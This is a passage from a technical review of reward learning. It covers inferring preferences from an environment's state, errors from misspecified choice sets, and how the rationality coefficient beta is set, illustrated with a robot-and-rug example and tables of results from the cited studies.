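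The rival methods did better on the far-away vase because their penalties do not depend on what Alice did. Alice would not have broken that vase whether she liked it or not, so the robot's inference was reasonable even though the outcome was bad. Oddly, the robot did better when it knew less about the starting point. When it considered every starting point equally likely, some of Alice's possible routes went through the vase, and the robot learned to protect it. The same change removed the robot's mistaken preference for carpets in the first room, which it had learned only because the few routes it considered usually crossed them. In the other worlds, most of the inferred weights shrank a little, but the robot still behaved well.

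Shah and colleagues describe these as demonstrations of the idea. They wrote the starting and final states themselves. The short list of features that the robot's reward could depend on also already included "number of broken vases", which left the robot much less to infer.

Combining the two rewards is also awkward. The inferred reward mostly favours leaving things as they are, while a person gives a robot a task because they want something to change. Shah and colleagues suggest, but did not attempt, separating the task Alice was doing from the conditions she kept to while doing it, so that the robot could adopt only the conditions.

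### Simulating backwards

The forward pass visits every state, which is impossible for a body with continuously moving joints. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample pasts instead. They train one network to predict the person's last action from the state it led to, and another to predict the state before that action. Alternating between the two networks, starting from the observed state, produces a plausible past. The learner then goes to the start of that past and simulates forward a person who acts on the current estimate of the reward function. It raises the weights on features that are more common in the backward run and lowers the weights on those that are more common in the forward run. If the current estimate is that the person likes breaking vases, the forward run contains a broken vase and the backward run an intact one, so the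 estimate moves towards keeping vases whole.

They also learn the features by training a network to compress and reconstruct states. The reward is still a weighted sum of these features, because an unrestricted reward function could explain a single state by assigning it a reward of 1 and every other state 0.

For the tests, they trained agents on the true reward in a physics simulator, took 1, 10 or 50 states from the agents' runs and gave the learner only those. Each state includes the speeds of the joints, which a photograph would not show. The table shows the true reward earned by learners with 10 states, averaged over three runs. The similarity method skips the simulation and rewards the robot for resembling the average observed state. Adversarial imitation, a family of methods that was also compared with LEOPARD, received the agent's actions as well as the states.

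| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Similarity to observed states | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | -296 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | -283 |
| Hopper, if a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, if a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

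Getting a cheetah to run from ten snapshots is impressive, but the table doesn't strongly support simulating the past, because the similarity method did as well or better on most tasks. Lindner and colleagues think a single state specifies running well. The pendulum score of 335 has a standard error of 333, which is what one perfect run and two failures would produce.

The simulation helps more when the state is misleading if taken at face value. In the battery world, only one battery was left, so the similarity method inferred that the robot should save it, while the 2021 algorithm, given the original hand-made features, had the robot put it in the train. The algorithm also learned to balance a cheetah on its front leg from a single state, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. It needed 50 states to learn a leaping gait close to the original. The similarity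 method's behavior resembled neither skill. The researchers judged these skills by watching videos, because their attempt to measure resemblance was inconclusive.

The method goes back only about ten steps. With 30 steps the results got worse, probably because errors in the backward models compound. The states also came from agents trained to maximise the reward, which is an easier source than people living in a house.

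### The version in the 2020 paper

Jeon and colleagues fit this evidence into reward-rational choice by treating the possible states as the choice set. The grounding function maps each state to the uniform distribution over the trajectories that end in it, and the choice formula then applies unchanged. This gives noticeably different answers in the rug example, though they describe it as almost the same as the original. A clean rug is worth 1 under both hypotheses, the average of 2 for going around and 0 for standing still. A marked rug is worth 3 if the rug does not matter and -1 if it does.

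| | Original | Choice version |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a clean rug in the formula | exp(2) + exp(0) = 8.39 | exp(1) = 2.72 |
| Chance of a clean rug if the rug does not matter | 0.295 | 0.119 |
| Chance of a clean rug if the rug matters | 0.958 | 0.881 |
| Probability that the rug matters, after a clean rug | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Probability that the rug matters, after a marked rug | 0.06 | 0.12 |

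The original sums probabilities, so each trajectory that leaves the rug clean adds to the chance of finding it clean, and the better one adds the most. The choice version averages the trajectories' rewards inside the exponent, so it counts the clean rug once however many trajectories lead to it, and the worse trajectory lowers the average. Averaging the two exponentials instead of adding them would raise 0.76 to 0.84, and averaging the rewards first accounts for the rest of the increase. Both changes make a clean rug less likely if the person doesn't care about the rug, so finding it clean is stronger evidence that they do.

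According to Jeon and colleagues, the two versions would be equivalent only if a linear rule replaced the exponential. Changing the rule isn't quite enough, because one version would still sum where the other averages. For example, if the rug does not matter, a linear rule gives a clean rug a probability of 2/5 by summing and 1/4 by averaging. The two versions agree in general only if the same number of trajectories leads to every state.

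A more serious problem is that the uniform average includes trajectories nobody would take. Suppose the person could also have paced around the edge of the rug for an hour, which is worth -10 under both hypotheses. In the original, this adds almost nothing to the sum, and the answer stays at 0.76. In the choice version, the average value of a clean rug falls to -2.67 and the answer rises to 0.98. That version now predicts that a person who minds marks on the rug will leave one 84% of the time. Real rooms allow far more aimless trajectories than sensible ones, so the original seems clearly better wherever a learner can compute it.

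The original can be written as a choice among states only if each state's value is the logarithm of its sum of exponentials. For a clean rug with beta at 1, that value is 2.13. This is higher than the reward for either way of leaving the rug clean, so it cannot be an average reward under any grounding.

### What the learner has to assume

The learner has to guess how long the person was there. Suppose they made ten trips instead of one, and marks never come off. Someone who doesn't care about the rug would leave it clean about once in 200,000 times, and someone who does would leave it clean 65% of the time, so a clean rug is close to proof that the person cares. A marked rug becomes weaker evidence that they don't care as the number of trips grows. Given a marked rug, the probability that they care is 0.06 after one trip, 0.26 after ten, and 0.50 after a hundred, because by then even a careful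 person has slipped.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the robot the wrong value for how long the person had been acting. If the robot assumed too short a time, it learned little, because one or two actions could serve almost any goal. If it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but was worse at learning which tasks to do. For example, a robot that assumes Alice took 100 steps to pick two apples infers that she can't have wanted them much. At worst, the robot did only as well as it did with the specified reward alone.

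The likelihood also treats the observed state as the end of what the person was doing. If a robot is switched on when someone is halfway through painting a room and has piled the furniture in the middle, it may conclude that they like the furniture there.

The learner also needs to know what the person could have done and what would have happened anyway. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase gathers dust under most reward functions, so a dusty vase is little evidence about whether anyone wants dust. The learner can reason this way only if it knows that dust settles by itself. Otherwise it may infer that somebody put the dust there. Some preferences leave no trace in people's actions. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did nothing to arrange. Lindner and colleagues note that a room may be messy because its owner is busy, so they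 think the state can reduce the need for other feedback but not replace it. They add that several people shape most places and get in each other's way, while the model includes only one person.

Both versions also assume that nobody arranged the state as a message. The inference would change if the person in the rug example knew how the robot would interpret the rug and left it in whichever condition would better inform the robot. The informative speaker from the rational speech acts model, with the original likelihood as the literal listener and beta at 1, gives 0.82 for a clean rug instead of 0.76.

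*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) presents a method in which people deliberately change the state of a scene to give feedback. The person moves objects while the robot's motion stays fixed, so the edit can only be about the moved object, whereas a push on the robot's arm changes many features at once. Ngui and colleagues report that edits let their learner distinguish features and learn preferences that it could not learn from corrections to the robot alone, such as preferences about the relations between objects. The learner receives the scene before and after the edit and treats the edit as intentional feedback, so it doesn't have to infer how long the person was there or what else they were doing.

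## What happens when the assumed options are wrong

An implicit choice set is a guess about the options a person had, and the learner's conclusion depends on that guess. When a person presses the off switch as the robot heads for the rug, the probability that the rug matters is 0.94 if the person could only press or wait, as Jeon and colleagues assume. It falls to 0.76 if the person could also have sent the robot around the rug. The learner can't tell from the press alone which set is right.

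With two hypotheses the mistake does no harm, because the robot goes around the rug at either probability. The mistake does matter if we bring back the hypothesis that the trip is not worth making and give all three equal prior odds. If the person could only press or wait, going around has an average value of 0.33 after the press, so the robot should try it. If the person could have redirected the robot but pressed instead, the probability that the trip is not worth making is 0.83. Going around then has an average value of -0.49, so the robot should stay where it is.

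### Five ways to get the set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error within reward-rational choice. In its example, a supermarket stocks two packets of peanuts. One is expensive with flashy packaging, and the other is plainer and cheaper and has more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

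They sort such errors first by whether the best option under the person's true reward function was open to the person (A) or existed only in the robot's assumed set (B). They then sort them by whether the robot's set is contained in the person's (1), contains it (2), or partly overlaps with it (3). B1 is impossible, because every option in the robot's set would also be open to the person. Freedman and colleagues also leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the robot's set, because the robot would then detect the error. The peanut example belongs to class B2.

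To compare the classes, the researchers simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, with varying amounts of lava on the way. It is told that the goal has a reward of 2, but must infer the weight on lava and the reward or penalty for each extra step. The researchers listed every path that would be optimal under at least one possible reward function and drew the two sets at random from that list. They drew six pairs of sets per class in each grid, for 24 cases per class. The simulated person always chose the best path in their own set, and the robot planned with the average of the reward functions it considered possible.

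Regret here is the true reward the robot would have earned by inferring from the person's real set of options, minus the true reward it earned by inferring from the wrong set. Regret can be negative because a robot using the real set still has to infer the reward function. This happens when the wrong set makes the robot more confident in something true.

| Class | Best option open to the person? | Robot's set compared with the person's | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
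|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | Overconfident | 0.040 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | Underconfident | -0.040 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | Overconfident | -0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | No | Too large | Underconfident | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | No clear pattern | 2.059 | 6.38 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set of options often left the robot's behaviour no worse. The damage was concentrated in a few cases. The worst regret was 1.2 in class A3, 1.6 in B2 and 24.7 in B3. The last figure is more than twelve times the value of reaching the goal, and that one case accounts for half of the total regret in B3. The mean B3 regret of 2.059 is therefore a poor guide to a typical error, but the experiment shows that B3 errors can be disastrous.

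### How feedback can teach the opposite of the truth

B3 is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In the A classes, the person picks the best option of all. In B2, the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, so if the person had any real choice, it includes something worse than what they picked. In B3, the robot's set may leave out the worse alternatives that the person rejected.

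Suppose the robot's set has n options, and the one the person picked, c, has the lowest reward under the true reward function r. Every term in the denominator of the choice formula is then at least as large as the numerator. If the signs are reversed, c becomes the best option, so

$$P(c \mid r) \le \frac{1}{n} \le P(c \mid -r).$$

A learner that considers both r and its exact opposite will move towards the opposite. A higher beta makes this worse, because the learner then treats the choice as more deliberate.

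In one of Freedman and colleagues' cases, a person who disliked both lava and long paths had two poor paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. With a B2 set, the robot correctly inferred that lava is bad, but it wrongly inferred that extra steps are good because its set contained shorter paths with the same amount of lava. With a B3 set, the person's path was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot wrongly concluded that the person liked both lava and long paths.

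Something similar can happen with the rug. Suppose furniture leaves a gap beside the rug wide enough for the robot but not for the person, who has to get to the other side. The person can take the short way across or a longer path down the middle of the rug, which is worth 2 if the rug does not matter and -3 if it does. The person cares about the rug, so they take the short way. The robot doesn't know about the furniture and assumes the usual three trajectories, of which crossing is the worst for someone who cares about the rug. It puts the probability that the rug matters at 0.06, so it crosses, with a regret of 3. If it had used the person's real options, it would have put the probability at 0.55 and gone around.

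### Why some errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a wrong choice set does no harm on average. Write R(C, c) for the true reward the robot earns if it sees feedback c, assumes the set C and acts on what it infers. If the person would give the same feedback c from either of two sets, C₁ and C₂, then

$$\text{Regret}(C_1, C_2) = R(C_1, c) - R(C_2, c) = -\,\text{Regret}(C_2, C_1),$$

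where the first set in the brackets is the person's and the second is the robot's. Swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret. If each pair is as likely to come up one way round as the other, the gains and losses cancel, and expected regret is zero. The same argument works for the change in confidence.

In the furniture example, the regrets from the two opposite mistakes cancel if the rug does not matter. The short way across is then the best option in both sets, so the person takes it either way. A robot that wrongly assumes the usual three trajectories assigns a probability of 0.94 to the rug not mattering and crosses it, for a reward of 3. With the correct set, that probability would have been 0.45 and the robot would have gone around, for a reward of 2. Its regret is -1, so the error helped. If the person had the usual three options and the robot assumed the furniture was there,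 its regret would be 1.

If the rug matters, nothing offsets the loss of 3. A person with the usual options would go around it, and a robot that assumed the furniture was there would recognise this as impossible. The theorem therefore covers the A classes, where the person picks the same best option from either set, but not the B classes. The average of -0.001 in class A3 agrees with it. The figures for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, which would almost never happen with two independent random samples, so the A2 cases are presumably the A1 cases with the sets swapped. If so, the match illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it.

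The symmetry condition is unlikely to hold outside a simulation. A designer who always assumes that people could have demonstrated any trajectory makes the same kind of error every time, so the errors don't cancel out. The theorem also assumes that the sets of options do not depend on what the person wants. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) studies choices where this assumption fails because different people face different sets. For example, someone who cares about the rug is more likely to have moved the furniture out of the way, which changes the available trajectories.

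### Too large or too small?

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Regret tended to be negative in A2, but the mean of -0.04 is well within the noise for 24 cases, so the evidence that A2 is beneficial is weak. The argument for larger sets therefore depends on avoiding B3.

The paper's own test of a realistic human bias complicates the advice to err toward a set of options that is too large. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because people can take the word "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and its larger set included a path that avoids the lava without ending at the goal. The person never considered that path and demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot's inference was poor and underconfident,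 with a regret of 0.666, about three times the B2 average.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite, that the robot assume too few options rather than too many. They work on robot arms for people with disabilities, who often cannot demonstrate what they want. A user trying to carry coffee upright may be unable to avoid spilling three quarters of it. If the robot assumes that the user could have spilled any amount, it concludes that they wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person never errs, assuming too many options can at worst make the robot certain of the wrong reward function, while assuming too few can at worst keep it from learning anything.

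They also prove that too large a set makes the learner overconfident, whereas simulations by Freedman and colleagues found that it usually made the learner underconfident. The results differ because noise is treated differently. With infinite beta, each added option can only rule out more reward functions, but with finite beta it can also dilute the evidence, as happens in the rug example when standing still is added to across and around. The effect depends on which option the learner adds, since adding across to a choice between around and standing still raises the probability that the rug matters from 0.50 to 0.76.

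Which advice is better depends on the options in question. Leaving out things the person really could have done makes B3 possible, so those belong in the set. Adding things the person could not have done causes the trouble in B2 and in the coffee example. In the furniture example, a robot that added the longer path to its three trajectories would still put the probability that the rug matters at only 0.07, because the error comes from believing that the person could have gone around. The usual set for demonstrations already contains all possible trajectories, so advice to make it larger doesn't help there.

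Jonnavittula and Losey build a smaller set from the demonstrations themselves. They add versions of each demonstration with small random errors, with fewer joystick commands, and with commands that change less, reasoning that someone who managed the demonstration could have managed these too. Waiting for the user to reveal their options would take too long, because people show the robot what they want, not everything they can do. If a user can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and beta is 5 with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

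### Tests with people

Jonnavittula and Losey tested their method with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-jointed arm. Each student demonstrated three tasks three to five times each: dropping rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker and carrying coffee. The researchers made the tasks hard to demonstrate by letting users control only the gripper's position, adding noise to the robot's motion, or making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved across the table.

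The robot that assumed users could demonstrate anything learned to copy their flawed demonstrations. The smaller set gave more accurate reward weights and lower regret, measured this time against the best trajectory under the true reward function. It also did better than a set containing only noisy versions of the demonstrations, so a small set also needs the right options. Participants rated the method higher than both alternatives (p < 0.01). The result is encouraging, but the researchers designed every task so that users could not show what they wanted, which is where a set of all trajectories does worst. The larger set might have done better with capable demonstrators. The method also has settings that may need tuning for each environment.

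Losey's group later applied a related idea to robots that imitate people without inferring a reward function. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) let the robot replace each demonstrated action with a nearby one the person might have meant, and look for a simple policy that explains all the demonstrations. Designers set a radius that limits how far the robot may depart from the demonstrated actions, and can widen it for beginners and narrow it for experts. In tests with 20 human demonstrators, including on an air hockey task, the robot learned better policies than with existing methods that also use a fixed set of demonstrations. These results support allowing for what people cannot do, but they do not test a choice set.

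Economists have studied the same problem with shoppers for longer. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) reports an experiment much like the supermarket example. In it, 149 Yale students each made 50 choices from random selections of ten goods at random prices. The students paid for one of their choices, so the decisions had consequences. The researchers made expensive goods more likely to appear on the screen.

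The researchers then fitted the choice formula as if every student had seen all ten goods every time. The estimated effect of price on choice was -0.054 per dollar, compared with -0.173 when they used the sets students had actually seen. The first fit confused how often students saw a good with how much they liked it, so students appeared hardly to mind high prices. This large error arose in a laboratory experiment where the formula fitted well once the researchers used the right sets.

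The assumed set can also leave out options that the person considered. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* deals with surveys that ask people which of several hypothetical products they would buy. If respondents can answer "none", they may be comparing the listed products with real ones that the researcher left out. A press of the off switch can be misread in the same way if the person had a third option in mind.

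Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015), in *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, estimated the size of such errors in environmental valuation, where researchers use people's choices to estimate how much they value a change. They simulated people who first discard any option that fails some cutoff. Models that ignored or misdescribed this step underestimated the value by 30 to 50%.

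### Noticing the mistake

Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default policy if the person does something outside the assumed set. This is sensible, but it works against their other advice, which favors larger sets. The larger the assumed set, the less often the person will act outside it, and if it contains all possible trajectories, the robot never falls back. The rule also doesn't catch the worst errors in their experiment, because the choice that teaches the robot the opposite of the truth is always in the assumed set.

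A more sensitive alarm flags choices that make little sense under any reward function the robot considers. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, developed one for pushes on a robot arm. Their robot learns less from a push that is not the best way of achieving any candidate objective, and in a user study this reduced unintended learning. They were addressing objectives missing from the robot's list, but a wrong choice set can produce the same symptom. In the rug example, neither hypothesis makes standing still the best choice. The person may think the trip is not worth making, or may not have known about the way around, and in either case the robot should be wary of its 0.76. This alarm would still miss the furniture example, because crossing is what someone who does not care about the rug would do.

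Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check its assumed set of options with the person, but they left the method for future work. Economists do this by surveying people about which products they considered, and sometimes by tracking their eyes. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl caution that eye-tracking software and similar tools measure things that correlate with considering an option, not consideration itself.

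Their own method needs only the choices. If the set is fixed and people follow the choice formula, changing the reward of option j affects the probability of option i by

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial r_j} = -\beta P_i P_j,$$

which is the same if i and j change places. A one-dollar rise in the price of a mug should therefore affect sales of a pen as much as a one-dollar rise in the price of the pen affects sales of the mug. If a price also affects whether people notice a product, the two effects differ, and the difference shows how much attention depends on price. From the students' choices alone, this approach gave price effects of -0.157 and -0.196 with two ways of fitting the model, much closer to -0.173 than the original -0.054. It also recovered the probability that each good had appeared.

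A household robot will rarely have thousands of choices to work with, or be able to vary the reward of one option at a time. When someone presses its off switch, it would do better to ask whether they knew they could have sent it around the rug.

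## Setting the rationality coefficient

Even with the right set of options, the learner needs a value for beta, which sets how much weight it gives a choice. Suppose the robot in the rug example heads across the rug and the person presses the off switch. The probability that the rug matters rises from 0.5 to 0.61 if beta is 0.2, to 0.94 if beta is 1, and to more than 0.999 if beta is 5.

A high beta also leads to firm conclusions from choices that make little sense. In the rug example, standing still is never the best option, yet a demonstration of it raises the probability that the rug matters to 0.76 at a beta of 1 and to 0.993 at a beta of 5. At the higher beta, standing still is extremely unlikely under both hypotheses, but Bayes' rule uses only their relative likelihoods, and standing still is about 150 times less likely if the rug doesn't matter.

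### Beta and the units of reward

Beta only multiplies reward in the choice formula, so a person with a beta of 1 and rewards of 3, 2 and 0 chooses exactly like a person with a beta of 0.1 and rewards of 30, 20 and 0. A learner can't tell them apart, however many choices it observes. If someone choosing between "across" and "around" picks "across" 73% of the time, the learner can infer only that beta times the difference in reward is about 1. The difference could be 1 with a beta of 1, or 0.2 with a beta of 5.

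In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the choice probabilities for a given beta determine the total reward of every trajectory up to an added constant, so assuming a beta also sets the unit of reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form from axioms that also leave the scale of utility free. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the noise is the same as halving every difference in reward. Either change turns a rater who gets a pair right 90% of the time into one who gets it right 75% of the time.

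A beta of 1 therefore doesn't indicate how careful a person is until the scale of the reward is fixed. The user can fix the scale by convention, for example by requiring the vector of reward weights to have length 1, or by using a known quantity. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people choose between allocations that come with payments, and beta multiplies both their unknown costs and the known payments. How strongly their choices respond to an extra dollar therefore shows beta on a dollar scale.

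If a robot learns from one kind of feedback, can infer rewards of any size and then follows the best trajectory, a wrong beta doesn't change what it does, because it only scales the inferred rewards up or down. Beta matters when something else fixes the size of the rewards. In the rug example, the two hypotheses fix it because their rewards are set numbers. A prior that favours small weights, a second kind of feedback with its own beta, and a hand-written reward to which the robot adds the inferred one also do this.

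### Calibrating on a known reward

Most earlier work left beta out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues asked whether it is worth measuring instead. They give the person a known reward function r′, ask for feedback as if that were what the person wanted, and pick the beta that makes the answers c₁ to c_m most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\beta\, r'(\psi(c_i)) - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}\exp\big(\beta\, r'(\psi(c))\big)\Big]$$

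Here r′(ψ(c)) is the average reward of the trajectories an option maps to. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-fitting beta makes the model's predicted average reward equal the average the person achieved. Suppose a researcher tells someone that the rug does not matter, and the person's five demonstrations are three across the rug, one around it and one standing still. Their average reward is 2.2, so the best-fitting beta is 0.4.

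If all five had gone across, the average would be 3, which only an infinite beta predicts. Someone with a beta of 1 would still do this 17% of the time. Calibrating on a few easy questions can therefore give a badly wrong beta, because the learner can't measure how often a person makes mistakes until they have made some.

Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate beta for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, using four random calibration rewards and five answers to each. They then collected five answers about a new reward function and inferred it with the fitted beta. The simulations used a 10 by 10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner and a 10% chance of a random slip. The reward function gave each colour a value, and the vector of four values had length 1, which fixed the scale. They scaled regret so that 0 matches a robot that knows the true reward and 1 matches random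 movement.

When simulated people followed the choice formula, calibration recovered beta with average errors of 0.05 to 0.06 for the three kinds of feedback. When they were very noisy, regret was much lower with the fitted beta than with the default of 1, and nearly as low as with the true beta. These results are expected when the simulated people fit the model exactly, so the tests with people who don't fit it are more informative.

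### People with systematic biases

The simulated people had one of three biases in how they valued the future. Myopic people discounted later rewards too steeply. People with an extremal bias cared mostly about the most intense moment of a trajectory, and optimists or pessimists misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Each person chose with a beta of 1 given these distorted values. The learner had no model of the bias and could only adjust beta.

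For demonstrations, fitting beta reduced regret for myopia and the extremal bias, but made no difference for optimism. When one simulated person had both myopia and the extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two could be noise. In other settings, a learner that knew the bias still did much better than one with a fitted beta. For myopic people, fitting beta helped substantially with comparisons but only slightly with stops.

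Beta can stand in for some biases because lowering it makes the learner trust the feedback less, but it can't represent the direction of the person's errors. A beta fitted on the calibration rewards also has to carry over to the new one, and for optimistic people the best-fitting beta varied a lot between reward functions. Extreme myopia caused a different problem. The choice formula described extremely myopic people's behaviour very well, but it did so about equally well under every reward function, so the learner couldn't identify the right one from their behaviour.

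### The study with people

Seven people aged 21 to 58 took part in the user study. Each saw five reward functions, displayed as a value for each colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each function. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and slide on in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and were shown how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour.

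For each of the five reward functions, the learner fitted beta to a person's answers for the other four and then inferred the fifth. This gave 35 trials. Compared with the default of 1, the fitted beta reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not significantly for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001).

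This is good evidence that one default value poorly describes someone struggling with a difficult interface. The tests appear to treat the 35 trials as independent although they come from seven people, so the p-values are probably too low. The study used displayed rewards, not participants' own preferences, for both calibration and testing. The results therefore don't address the harder question of whether a beta measured on an assigned reward holds for what people really want.

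### Too high or too low

When beta can't be measured accurately, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. In their simulations, overestimating beta raised regret, while underestimating it hardly did. For myopic demonstrators, lowering the assumed value from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those with the fitted beta, and raising it to 5 made them worse. Underestimating beta made the inferred weights less accurate, but the robot behaved about as well.

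Their argument has three steps. If the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever beta the learner assumes. As the assumed beta rises, the learner concentrates its probability on fewer reward functions. Finally, if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function r* shrinks exponentially in the assumed beta:

$$P(c \mid r^*) \le \exp\big(-\hat\beta\,[\,r^*(c^*) - r^*(c)\,]\big)$$

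where c* is the best option and c the one the person picked. If the rug does not matter and the person hits the off switch by accident, the bound is 0.55 for an assumed beta of 0.2, 0.05 for 1 and 0.0000003 for 5.

The first step claims too much. Someone who values crossing the rug at 5 is more likely to cross than someone who values it at 3, so after seeing a person cross, the learner would rate the first reward function as more probable even if the second is true. A weaker claim is enough for the argument. If the person picks the best of n options, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n at any beta, so one correct choice can lower the odds of the true reward function by at most a factor of n. One mistake can lower them by more than that if the assumed beta is high.

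This asymmetry is in the robot's beliefs, but regret also depends on how the robot acts on them. The table gives the average regret in the rug example when each hypothesis is true half the time and the robot sees one or five demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Person's true beta | Robot assumes 0.2 | Robot assumes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
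| 5 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

With one demonstration, guessing the rationality coefficient too low leads to a larger loss than guessing it too high, 0.29 compared with 0.16. The cautious robot never crosses the rug, even for people who would like it to. With five demonstrations, guessing too high leads to a slightly larger loss, 0.22 compared with 0.19.

With unlimited demonstrations, the advice to guess beta low is clearly right. A robot that assumes 0.2 for a person whose beta is 5 needs three demonstrations of crossing instead of one, and then it behaves correctly. When the rug matters, a person whose beta is 0.1 still crosses it 29% of the time by mistake. If the robot assumes 5 for that person, each crossing moves the log odds by 15 towards the rug not mattering, and each other choice moves them back by only 5, so the robot becomes increasingly certain of the wrong answer. Guessing low is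 a weaker rule for a learner that has to act on a single press.

Another safeguard, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as an alternative to beta, is to assume that the person answers at random a fixed fraction of the time, however obvious the question. If that fraction is 10%, a press at a beta of 5 raises the probability that the rug matters to 0.95 instead of more than 0.999, so one mistaken press no longer makes the learner almost certain.

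### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Reward learning often starts with demonstrations and then refines the learned reward with comparisons. But Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations lose their advantage over comparisons when people give very noisy feedback.

The rug example shows this crossover once it includes the third hypothesis, that the trip is not worth making. The table gives the average information, in bits, from a demonstration and from the most informative comparison, going across versus standing still. All three hypotheses start equally likely, so 1.58 bits would identify the right one.

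| Beta | Demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.90 |

A reliable person's demonstration points to one of three hypotheses, while a comparison has only two possible answers. At low beta, the comparison benefits from excluding the option of going around, a middling choice that an unreliable person often demonstrates. Ghosal and colleagues built a larger example on the same principle, with many safe options of modest value and a few extreme ones. It favoured comparisons below a beta of about 1 and demonstrations above it. Comparisons lose their advantage when the reward has many unknown parts, because the learner has to guess which part to ask about.

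The recipe therefore works only if the demonstrators are good. For a task that people find hard to demonstrate, the learner should start with comparisons. At very low beta, though, the learner gets little information from either kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues also did not count the time and effort that each kind takes. A comparison that gives slightly less information may still be the better choice if it takes a tenth of the time.

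A learner that chooses its own questions also uses beta twice, to choose what to ask and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, the true betas were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, but the learner used a default of 1 for all three. This hurt mainly by making it ask the wrong questions. In another simulation, the default of 10 was too high for every type of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable type. The learner then mostly asked for the right type of feedback but trusted the answers far too much.

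More reliable people are not always more informative either. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) describe a system that recommends conferences to a student and asks professors which types of paper are more relevant. To choose between two of the conferences, the system needs to determine whether papers on applications are worth 8 or 6, when papers on benchmarks are worth 5. A professor with a beta of 50 picks applications every time in both cases, so the answers give the order but not the size of the gap. A noisier professor makes more errors when the gap is smaller, so the error rate gives information about its size. Too much noise makes this impractical, though. Their example of a noisy professor has a beta of 0.01 and would pick applications 50.7% of the time if they are worth 8 and 50.2% if they are worth 6, and telling these apart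 would take tens of thousands of answers. At a beta of 1 the figures are 95% and 73%, and a few dozen answers would be enough.

### A different beta for each answer

A person's reliability also varies from one question to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose setting beta separately for each comparison between two outputs of a language model. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula turns that into beta:

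$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k\,(\theta - D))}$$

The threshold θ sets the value of D around which beta, and with it trust, falls, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.4 and k = 30, the values used for the larger dataset, beta is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5.

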